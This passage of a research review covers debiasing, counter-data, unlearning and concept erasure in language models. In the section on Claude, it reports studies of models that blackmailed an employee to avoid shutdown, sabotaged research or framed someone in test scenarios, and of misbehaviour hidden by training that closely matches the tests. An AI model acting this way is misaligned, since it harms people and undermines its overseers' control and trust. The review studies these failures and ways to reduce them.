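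Another remedy is to make the counter-data resemble natural text. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the sentences for which the small model's uncertainty about the meaning was highest, for example the top 30%. Models fine-tuned on the remaining sentences became less biased than models fine-tuned with plain swapping, and they kept their ability to predict text. The largest of these models had about a billion parameters.

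### Changing the proportions

Swapping requires terms with obvious partners. "He" has one, but a story about a murderous computer doesn't become a story about a kind one when a program exchanges a few words. A developer can instead show the model the rarer kind of story more often. If a share $p$ of the stories on a subject carry the unwanted pattern and the developer repeats all the others $r$ times, the share becomes

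$$p' = \frac{p}{p + r(1-p)}$$

If 90% of the stories on a subject follow a pattern, reducing that share to 50% by repeating the other stories means including each of them nine times. Repetition adds no new plots or arguments, so material soon runs short when the pattern dominates its subject.

Increasing how often a model mentions a group may not remove its stereotypes about that group. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined the people whom OLMo 3 invented for stories about different occupations. Post-training increased the share of women in every kind of job, but the base model's stereotypes about which jobs women do persisted. A developer who counted only the total number of women would have thought the problem was shrinking. Word counts in the post-training data also did not predict the increase. The first set of examples had only 7.7% more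 female words than male ones, and its mentions of occupations leaned towards men.

Governments have changed the proportions of training text on a much larger scale, probably without meaning to influence AI. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and another 199,000 articles from an official news app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long passages with these articles. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the Chinese documents and about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia.

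The share was much higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, ranging from about 3% to 24% depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a filter that blocked such sites would have missed most of them. Web crawlers can also collect articles from state outlets more easily than from commercial ones, because state outlets often don't charge readers.

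To test whether such text changes a model, the team continued the pretraining of three copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on random Chinese web pages. All three copies then had ordinary post-training in English. A judge compared each copy's answers to political questions in Chinese with the original model's answers, so a rate of 50% would mean no change.

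All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect. After training on only 6,400 of them, the copy gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. After 64,000, it said China was a democracy and not an autocracy, while the copy trained on random web pages still called China an autocracy.

This is good evidence that coordinated text can shift a political narrative, because the comparison with unscripted news controls for language and subject. It probably understates how many articles are needed, because Llama 2 had been trained on little Chinese text that could contradict them, and they came late in training. The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. Waight and colleagues think an institution has most influence if it publishes a great deal, repeats the same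 phrases and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus. A developer trying to outweigh a narrative would need much the same conditions, but English-language stories about AI are not scarce.

The Chinese case may not be unusual. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gathered 118 million state media articles and found state media from 136 countries in pretraining corpora.

### Why Claude fell back on old stories

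Adding new documents is the most flexible method, and Anthropic now uses it in training its Claude models. In 2025 the company reported that leading models from several developers sometimes blackmailed people in invented scenarios. In one, an AI assistant reads a company's email and learns that the employee who is about to shut the assistant down is having an affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, explain how Anthropic dealt with this problem in its Claude 4 models. They concluded that post-training had mostly failed to cover such situations, after considering whether it had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used conversations without tools. When the model had a mailbox and faced a threat of shutdown, they argue, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as its pretraining data suggested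 an AI would.

A change of name supports this account. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, the team replaced "Claude" with other names chosen at random. Claude Sonnet 4 then behaved badly much more often, although it also did so fairly often under its own name. One way to picture the explanation is as a mixture of two characters. Let $c$ be the weight the model gives to the trained Claude character in a situation, and let $m_C$ and $m_A$ be the rates at which Claude and a generic fictional AI would misbehave there. The overall rate is

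$$r = c\,m_C + (1-c)\,m_A$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $m_C$ is 2% and $m_A$ is 60%. In an ordinary chat, with $c$ at 0.99, the model misbehaves 2.6% of the time. In a strange setting where $c$ drops to 0.6, it misbehaves 25% of the time. More training on being Claude in chats would hardly help in the strange setting. Stories that lowered $m_A$ to 20% would cut the rate there to about 9%, even if the model slipped out of character just as often.

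Kutasov and colleagues tried this with 14 million tokens of fiction about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to think and behave. None of the stories was written to resemble the blackmail test. A base model trained on the stories and then on a general set of sample conversations misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the conversations.

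A larger collection included invented blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution. Training on more than 300 million tokens of such documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The best result came from a large set that emphasised positive stories, which reduced the rate from 65% to 19%. Rates were still falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

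The company infers that science fiction caused the original behaviour, but it didn't train a model without the fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped. The success of the stories doesn't prove that science fiction was the cause, because good examples could outweigh a tendency that came from thrillers about human blackmailers, from research papers on AI safety or from no particular text at all. The test with 14 million tokens also didn't include a model trained on the same amount of unrelated fiction. Liu and colleagues' neutral news articles show why that comparison matters. The company is also unsure what the stories need to contain. Some showed an AI setting boundaries or handling self-criticism in a healthy way, but any stories about a kind AI might work just as well.

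### Showing the right action and giving the reasons

Training a model directly on examples of the right behaviour worked surprisingly badly at first. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios that resembled their tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did nothing wrong. Its average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

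They then generated new responses to the same kind of scenario with an extra instruction that told the model, for example, to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception. They deleted this instruction before training on the responses. The model refused to do wrong in both sets, but in the new one it more often discussed its values and explained its choice. Training on the best of these sets reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when the team cut every set to 8,000 transcripts, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

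In the most efficient set, the user faced the dilemma instead of the AI. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and Claude gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of the earlier scenarios, which had lowered the rate to about 1%. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

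That comparison is more convincing than the one with the stories. Both models trained on the same kinds of questions and only one had the rewritten answers, so general forgetting can't easily explain the gap between them. The reasons themselves may not have made the difference, since rewriting may also have improved the answers in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a counter-example to a diffuse pattern should show why a character acts well, because a story in which the robot just doesn't revolt may teach little.

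The form of the text matters too. Models learned the constitution's contents less well when the team turned documents about it into questions and answers. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model learns facts about the world from documents, but may learn that assistants make things up if it trains on chats where an assistant suddenly states new facts.

### Teaching compassion for animals

The effects of counter-data have to last through later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, chose care for animals because ordinary post-training hardly addresses it, which would make later changes easier to interpret. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,500 documents, many of them styled as institutional reports. The documents presented attention to animal welfare as something that competent organisations practise and that helpful, honest AI systems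 develop naturally, without ever telling the reader to care about animals.

The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on these documents and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They tested both with 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife and imaginary species, and a language model graded the answers. Then they trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

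| Further training on ordinary examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage was large at first, but most of it disappeared after 2,500 examples, and by 5,000 the remaining difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper lists among its contributions an increase that survives later fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The comparison was also uneven, because the first copy was trained on 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the second on 0.19 million.

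A fairer comparison used documents about urban density that were made in the same way. The model trained on the animal welfare documents scored 55.7% and the one trained on the urban density documents scored 44.8%, so the subject accounted for about 11 points. The animal welfare documents also made the model more compassionate towards people, although they never mentioned people, and this effect did last through further training.

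The scores may partly reflect style. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both wrote the documents and graded the answers, and documents written by two other models produced scores eight or nine points lower. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini writes better training data, but it may just give higher scores to answers that sound like its own.

Tice and colleagues found that the effects of their documents lasted much better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain the difference, since they added documents to a model that was already an assistant. But when they started from a base model in another experiment, ordinary fine-tuning also sharply reduced compassion. The amount of text could also explain the difference, since Tice's team added about a thousand times as much.

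Anthropic's improvements also lasted through further training that rewarded the model for good behaviour. But that training was meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Training on ordinary instructions about other subjects is a harder test, and a commercial model goes through a great deal of it.

### Where the old pattern returns

Counter-data outweighs an old pattern without removing it from the model, so the model may revert to that pattern when a prompt doesn't resemble the counter-data.

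Language is one such boundary. When Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted articles in simplified Chinese, its answers changed most in Chinese, followed by Japanese and then Korean, which share some characters with Chinese. Its English answers changed less. Commercial models also seem to give different narratives in different languages. Research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions about Chinese politics and judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. They found no difference for questions unrelated to China.

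Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models tended to favour the government more in the local language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for a newer model, GPT-5.5. Adding millions of English stories about trustworthy AI might therefore change a model's behaviour much less in Hindi or Arabic than in English.

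Claude's behavior similarly depended on how close a situation was to its training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the blackmail test and almost stopped blackmailing people. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training drew on the newer methods. Training so close to the test made the misbehavior harder to detect but did not remove it.

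Even the broader documents didn't fully replace the older character. Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on the constitution what Claude thinks about a question and, separately, "what do you think". The answers differed, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. The models had learned what Claude believes without always answering as Claude, so an evaluation that addresses them only as Claude could miss how they behave when addressed differently.

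## Unlearning a concept after training

Unlike counter-data, unlearning is meant to remove a pattern from the model, and it costs a tiny fraction of what training a new one would. It has had some success with subjects that a developer can name and describe in a few dozen questions. Even then, models that seemed to have lost the information often gave it when researchers asked differently.

### Two goals in one loss

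Most methods fine-tune the model to minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_F(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_R(\theta)$$

The forget term $\mathcal{L}_F$ falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain term $\mathcal{L}_R$ falls as the model's behaviour on the retain set gets closer to its behaviour before unlearning. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

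The simplest forget term is gradient ascent, which runs ordinary training backwards. For a question $x$ with an unwanted answer $y$, it uses

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

so lowering the loss makes the answer less likely. A probability can always get smaller, which means that this loss has no lower limit. Training keeps pushing long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and the model may lose the ability to write coherent text.

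*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a fix based on DPO, the post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. Negative preference optimization (NPO) needs only the worse ones. Let $r$ be the probability of the unwanted answer under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,\log\!\big(1+r^{\beta}\big)$$

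Compared with gradient ascent, this method multiplies each gradient by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The multiplier starts at 1. With $\beta$ at 1, it drops to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than at the start, so training slows as the model forgets. With $\beta$ close to 0, the multiplier stays near 1 and the method behaves like gradient ascent.

Representation misdirection, or RMU, which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), changes the model's activations and not its answers directly. If $h_\theta(x)$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer and $h_0(x)$ for those of the original model, the two terms together are

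$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises such pushes for ignoring which features the activations encode. This matters most if wanted and unwanted knowledge share the same features.

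### Deciding what to forget and what to keep

All these methods need someone to supply the two sets, but broad requests come with no ready list of examples. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually handle a request to forget a person, a bias or an ability by collecting related samples and unlearning those. Nobody knows how much of the concept these samples cover.

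*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the forget set and the retain set as asymmetric. The forget set is finite, but forgetting has to extend to every way of asking about its contents. The retain set has to represent all the model's other knowledge, which nobody can list. In practice, the retain set determines what the model forgets, because forgetting spreads to related knowledge that the set doesn't protect.

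A developer who wanted a model to unlearn the story of the rebellious machine could easily generate a thousand stories about murderous computers for the forget set. *Frankenstein*, histories of slave revolts, AI safety papers and reviews that mock the plot would belong in the retain set. But these texts most resemble the forget set, so the forget and retain terms of the loss would often push the same weights in opposite directions. If the developer left them out of the retain set, the model could lose them along with the story.

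This risk is measurable even for single facts. Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, show that, under simplifying assumptions, an update that changes how a model represents one text must also change how it represents sufficiently similar texts. They then made a model unlearn a set of facts and tested it on others it was supposed to keep. The model gave the right answer an average probability of 0.85 for the quarter of the kept facts whose representations were least similar to those of the unlearned facts, and 0.75 for the most similar quarter.

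### The Harry Potter experiment

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, the best-known attempt to unlearn a piece of popular culture, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B, an open chat model, forget J. K. Rowling's novels. Gradient ascent didn't suit the task. If Harry introduces himself with the words "my name is", penalising the next word mainly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. If the text names Ron as his best friend, penalising "Ron" makes the model more likely to predict "Hermione".

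The researchers therefore estimated what a model that had never read the books would predict at each point. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and assumed that any token the copy scored higher than the original did was related to Harry Potter. They lowered the scores of those tokens:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,\max\!\big(0,\ v_{\text{copy}} - v_{\text{original}}\big)$$

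Here $v$ is the list of scores for all possible next tokens, and $\alpha$ was 5. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 expressions specific to the books and suggest neutral substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They put the substitutes into the text and recorded the original model's predictions. Finally, they combined the two estimates and fine-tuned the model to make the resulting neutral predictions on the original text.

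The unlearning took about one hour on a single graphics processor, compared with 184,000 hours for pretraining. The new model described Harry Potter as "a British actor, writer, and director". Its "familiarity" score, based on how it continued 300 prompts about the books, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. General ability declined slightly, with accuracy on HellaSwag, for example, falling from 57.7% to 55.7%. The researchers found a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and published the model so that others could look for more.

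Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, took up the invitation and tested the model. Its familiarity score was 77% lower than the original model's, and stayed lower when they translated the prompts into Spanish and Russian. But a model gets a high familiarity score by writing words specific to Harry Potter, which this one had learned to avoid. When they asked it trivia questions instead, it did nearly as well as the original on questions with two options and slightly better on short-answer questions. Linear probes found the right answers to easy questions in its activations just as accurately as in the original's.

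The model's familiarity with Harry Potter rose when the prompt contained a summary of the books or the first few lines of the first one. It came close to the original level after training on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of their text. The retraining result is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the model could have relearned it from those sentences. The trivia and probe results are stronger evidence, since they involved no retraining. Unlearning also made the model less familiar with English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films.

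*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) gives examples in which a model still answered questions in Russian with Harry Potter facts after apparently successful unlearning. This is consistent with the lower familiarity scores in Russian, because a model can avoid the books' vocabulary when it continues a story and still answer a direct question. The paper attributes the difficulty of unlearning to how common the subject is in pretraining data.

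Harry Potter should be easier to unlearn than most cultural subjects. Many documents mention the books, but nearly all of them use distinctive names. Eldan and Russinovich thought the names had probably helped, and they were unsure whether their method could remove "ideas, concepts, or cultural perspectives". Their doubt makes sense because the substitution step works only on fixed expressions such as "Quidditch".

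### Asking the same thing in more ways

Newer tests show that a narrow evaluation can easily miss a failure to unlearn. Peleg and colleagues chose four topics, including the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, and listed 25 facts about each. They asked about every fact in three ways. For example, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart, and a reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds. An indirect question refers to the disaster of January 1986 without naming the shuttle. Each question had 15 variants, and a fact counted as forgotten only if none of them revealed it.

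They first trained Llama-3.2-3B on direct questions alone, with a retain set of questions about related topics. They then repeated the training with a broader collection that included reverse questions and a more varied retain set. The table gives the share of the *Challenger* facts that the model still knew. The last column gives its accuracy after the narrow training on other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight.

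| Method | Narrow training: direct questions | Narrow training: all questions | Broad training: all questions | Other facts about the shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| NPO | 16% | 96% | 12% | 16% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

NPO and RMU seem to have removed nearly everything when judged on direct questions alone, but including the other questions showed that they removed almost nothing. All the methods also damaged the model's knowledge of the shuttle itself, because the narrow retain set contained no questions about it. General knowledge hardly changed except with gradient ascent, so a standard exam would have missed most of the damage.

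Some of the forgetting depended on the name alone. After the narrow training, most of the models gave a wrong answer or gibberish when asked which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger". RMU disrupted answers whenever "Challenger" was capitalized but had no effect when it was in lower case.

JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' method, does much better. It trains the model to respond that it can't verify the information, even after it has begun to answer, while keeping its answers to the retain questions the same. After unlearning all four topics in turn, the model showed knowledge of 3% of the facts, down from 95%. Questions in other languages and attempts to trick it revealed no more. Its accuracy fell from 53.2% to 51.6% on the whole retain set, and from 44.0% to 38.7% on the closest neighbours.

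Unlearning can therefore work well on a bounded topic. But Peleg and colleagues had to write out the facts, sort related topics into 16 levels of closeness, and add questions that shared only a word or a sentence pattern with the target. For a diffuse concept, people would find it hard to agree even on what belongs at the closest level. The method also makes the model refuse, which works better for a question about a disaster than for a stereotype that affects the model's choice of pronoun.

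### Common sense and self-written forget sets

Common-sense knowledge seems harder to unlearn than encyclopedic facts. Dahal and colleagues took facts from Wikidata, such as who directed a film, and everyday relations from ConceptNet, such as what an object is used for. They scored forgetting from 0 to 1, with higher scores when the model gave less of the right answer.

On the Wikidata facts, NPO raised Llama-3-8B's forgetting score from 0.07 to 0.64 for direct questions, but only from 0.10 to 0.21 for reversed ones. Telling the model to act as if it didn't know the answer produced a perfect score on direct questions, but the model then refused 71.5% of the time, and its score on facts it was supposed to keep fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The paper's own method, NEDS, adds a penalty for changes to closely related facts. It scored 1.00 on direct questions and 0.73 on reversed ones, and the score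 for retained facts fell only to 0.70.

On the ConceptNet relations, gradient ascent and NPO had little effect. Dahal and colleagues suggest that common sense is more deeply embedded in the weights. A question about what something is for may have several right answers, which makes the test less precise. But this should have made forgetting look easier, because a model that switched from one right answer to another would have seemed to forget the first. The result fits the idea that redundancy protects knowledge, since many texts assume that knives cut and few mention a particular film's director. These relations are still short statements, though, so they only partly resemble a cultural pattern.

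The retain facts in this test were also unusually safe from damage, because Dahal and colleagues chose ones more than three links away from the forgotten answer in a network of facts. On another benchmark, which uses ordinary text about well-known people and has no such separation, NEDS lowered accuracy on the target facts from 79.6% to 50.9% and on neighbouring facts from 90.7% to 57.7%. The researchers attribute the drop on neighbouring facts to their entanglement with the target. A concept such as rebellion would have many entangled neighbours and few facts far enough away to be safe.

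When nobody can list what a model knows about a subject, it may be possible to get the list from the model's own output. In *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to describe a person in sentences and in short statements of the form "subject, relation, object". They applied gradient ascent or NPO to both, and kept prompting the model for new statements during unlearning.

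The test covered 30 real people, one at a time. It measured forgetting by asking the model to name each person from a description and to give facts about them when given the name. It used only questions the model had answered correctly before. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, which scored 62.2% on general ability at the start.

| Training text and method | Target: name | Target: facts | Other people: names | Other people: facts | General ability |
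|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 12.4% | 45.0% |
| Wikipedia, NPO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 11.2% | 31.4% | 57.1% |
| Self-written, gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Self-written, NPO | 0.0% | 0.0% | 68.9% | 84.5% | 59.9% |

Unlearning with self-written text was much more selective than unlearning with Wikipedia, but forgetting one person still reduced the model's ability to name others by about 30%. The short statements it wrote covered only 38% of what it knew about the target. When the researchers prompted it with a list of relations, such as occupation and birthplace, coverage rose to 88%, and accuracy in naming other people rose to 74.2%. The more complete forget set therefore helped preserve the retained knowledge, perhaps because the model needed less aggressive training to forget the target.

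Yamashita and colleagues use "concept" narrowly, to mean one named entity and the facts directly attached to it. They leave procedures, such as how to make a bomb, and more implicit or distributed knowledge to future work. A model asked about rebellious machines could probably list HAL 9000 and Skynet and describe what they did. Unlearning those facts might make it worse at film trivia without changing how it continues a scene in which engineers are about to switch off a computer. Stereotypes pose a similar problem, because a model may deny that nurses are usually women and still refer to a nurse as "she".

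### Unlearning a stereotype

Even the goal is different for stereotypes. The model should become equally likely to use a given word whichever social group the sentence mentions, without forgetting words like "nurse" or "she". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) pursue this goal with a method called BiasUnlearn in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*.

Its loss has three parts. NPO makes stereotyped sentences less likely, ordinary training makes matching anti-stereotyped sentences more likely, and a third term keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original's. The researchers also put some anti-stereotyped sentences in the forget set to slow the change. If the model starts to prefer anti-stereotypes for one kind of bias, they swap the two sets for that kind.

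They trained and tested the models on different parts of StereoSet, which covers stereotypes about gender, profession, race and religion. An unbiased model would have a stereotype score of 50. StereoSet's language score measures how often a model prefers a meaningful sentence to one with an irrelevant word. Before unlearning, this score was 92.3 for Mistral-7B and 94.1 for Llama3-8B.

| Method | Mistral-7B: stereotype score | Mistral-7B: change in language score | Llama3-8B: stereotype score | Llama3-8B: change in language score |
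|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2 | – | 67.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning on anti-stereotypes | 47.6 | +1.7 | 55.2 | +4.3 |
| Self-Debias, which uses prompts | 54.5 | −33.0 | 57.5 | −35.8 |
| CAFIE, which adjusts output probabilities | 63.9 | −5.4 | 64.4 | −5.1 |
| BiasEdit, which edits weights | 45.9 | −13.6 | 45.2 | −26.1 |
| BiasUnlearn | 49.9 | −1.4 | 51.7 | −0.4 |

BiasUnlearn brought both models close to 50 with little loss of language ability. The chat versions did about as well as before on most other tasks. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, Mistral fell from 6.60 to 6.49 and Llama from 7.83 to 7.68. Liu and colleagues take the higher language scores from plain fine-tuning as a sign that the model had adapted too closely to the test's style.

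The near-perfect stereotype scores may somewhat overstate the method's success. The researchers decided when to swap the sets by checking results on a development set, and they used StereoSet's development set as their test set. If these were the same sentences, the researchers were adjusting the method towards a score of 50 on the test itself. CrowS-Pairs, a separate collection of sentence pairs, avoids this problem, and the results there are still good, with Mistral's score falling from 63.0 to 51.2 for gender and from 69.5 to 51.4 for religion. But both tests compare single sentences, so they don't show whether the model would still give most of the nurses in its stories female names.

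BiasUnlearn also relies heavily on training with anti-stereotyped sentences. In an experiment with GPT-2 Large, removing this training lowered the language score from 93.0 to 57.7. Making stereotypes less likely was therefore not enough, and the model also had to be trained on alternatives. This makes the method closer to the rebalancing methods of the previous section than to deletion.

Activation-based unlearning can reduce stereotypes too. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that a variant of representation misdirection made Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B choose fewer stereotyped answers and more anti-stereotyped ones on StereoSet.

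### How unlearned material comes back

Researchers have restored unlearned material with little effort. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) tested RMU and an older method, and found that retraining on harmless data brought back the unlearned harmful abilities. Simple changes to the prompt also raised scores sharply. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, cite other studies in which the knowledge returned after training on related or unrelated text, or after the weights were stored with less numerical precision.

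Neither unrelated text nor lower precision can supply a missing fact, so the unlearning had only suppressed the knowledge. The filter in Deep Ignorance, by contrast, had kept most of it out of the model.

Resistance to relearning depends on the method and the retraining text. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) finds that methods such as NPO generally hold up better when retraining covers the forgotten subject, while methods such as RMU hold up better when it covers something else. A developer who tests only one kind of retraining could therefore choose a method that fails under the other. JensUn++ is a partial exception to the general pattern. In Llama-3.2-3B, the first three topics stayed completely forgotten while the model unlearned later ones, and the method also left the least knowledge after retraining on the retain set.

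A model can also fail to give an answer without resembling one that never knew it. Cho and colleagues measured this with TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can easily train a comparison model that has never read about some of them. Let $p_U$ be the probabilities that the unlearned model gives to possible answers, and $p_N$ those of the model that never saw the authors. Their measure, FADE, is

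$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_N}\!\left[\log\frac{p_N(y)}{p_U(y)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_U}\!\left[\log\frac{p_U(y)}{p_N(y)}\right]$$

which is 0 if the two models behave identically. Many unlearned models ended up further from the comparison model than they had been before unlearning.

The benchmark's own score did not reflect such failures. When the team used gradient ascent to unlearn 1% of TOFU, the score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, where 0 is best, even though the model still repeated some original answers word for word. The score used paraphrased answers, and when the team recalculated it with the original wording, the score fell to −31.05.

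A model never trained on text about an author will usually give a plausible but made-up answer about them, but a model made to unlearn that author may write nonsense. In Peleg and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent with a retain term produced gibberish in 84% of answers about the forgotten topics. Someone trying to identify what a developer removed could look for topics on which an otherwise fluent model writes gibberish.

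For a stereotype, suppression might be good enough if it lasted. Liu and colleagues argue that once a base model is free of bias, versions fine-tuned from it will be largely unbiased too. Their evidence is that weight changes learned on a base model also reduced bias when added to its chat version, lowering Mistral's stereotype score from 65.2 to 53.6. But the chat model had already finished its training, so this doesn't show that the effect would survive further training.

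Further training is a particular problem when unlearning diffuse patterns. Text about cooking or tax law won't mention when the *Challenger* broke apart, but ordinary web pages reflect stereotypes without stating them. A model could relearn a stereotype from such pages even if unlearning had removed every trace of it.

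## Erasing a concept from a model's internal representations

In unlearning by fine-tuning, the training algorithm determines which weights change. Concept erasure instead locates the concept in the model's activations and removes it there. One can treat the activations at each layer as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If a concept corresponds to a single direction in that space, a program can subtract the activations' component along that direction and leave the rest unchanged. Removing a concept will probably damage others if they share the same region of the space.

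### Removing gender from word embeddings

Researchers first tried this on word embeddings. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by how far its vector pointed from "she" towards "he". They estimated a gender direction $g$ of length 1 from ten such pairs of words, then removed it from every word that isn't gendered by definition:

$$w' = w - (w\cdot g)\,g$$

After this step, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", and the embeddings still did well on tests of word similarity.

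Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that the method had mostly hidden the bias. They took the 500 words that had leaned most towards "he" and the 500 most towards "she", and used an algorithm to sort them into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the treatment. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original bias correctly for 88.9% of them, down from 98.3%. The classifier was 96.5% accurate on embeddings from a rival method, which trained new embeddings with most of the gender information in one coordinate that could be discarded.

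The bias survived because words that had been close to each other stayed close. After the removal, the similarity of two words $w$ and $v$ is

$$w'\cdot v' = w\cdot v - (w\cdot g)(v\cdot g)$$

If two word vectors each have length 1 and a gender component of 0.2, erasing that component lowers their similarity by only 0.04. "Nurse" therefore stays close to words such as "receptionist" and "caregiver", and a classifier can infer its gender association from these neighbours.

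The clustering result is worse for the method than it may look, because a linear classifier could also have separated the two clusters. The program assigned each word to the nearer of two centres, which makes the boundary between the clusters flat. The two groups of words must therefore have differed along directions other than the one from "she" to "he".

### An eraser with a guarantee

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly what an eraser must remove to defeat every linear reader. Let $X$ be the activations for a randomly chosen text and $Z$ its label, such as the gender of the person it describes. Their eraser changes an activation vector $x$ to

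$$r(x) = x - W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is the average activation vector. The matrix $W$ rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. $\Sigma_{XZ}$ contains the covariance of each coordinate with the label. The matrix $P$ projects onto the span of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$, the directions that correlate with the label after rescaling. The formula centres the vector, rescales it, picks out the part that correlates with the label, scales that part back and subtracts it from the original vector. For a label with two values, the formula removes at most one direction.

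Afterwards, the average activation vector is the same for every label. That is enough to defeat linear readers, because for any convex loss $\ell$, which includes the usual ones, a linear reader with weights $a$ and offset $b$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(a\cdot X+b,\,z)\mid Z=z\big]\ \ge\ \ell\big(a\cdot\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z]+b,\,z\big)$$

On the right, the reader receives only the average for each label. If these averages are equal, its output is always the same, so no linear reader can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues also proved that the averages must be equal for this to hold. LEACE moves the activations the least, on average, of all linear maps that make the averages equal. The guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser.

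The researchers tested the erasure method on BERT with short biographies of people in 28 professions. After erasure, linear classifiers could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting the profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Before erasure, the profession classifier had recognised some professions more readily in one gender than in the other. A measure of this gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure, but rose to 0.158 when the researchers refitted the classifier to the erased vectors.

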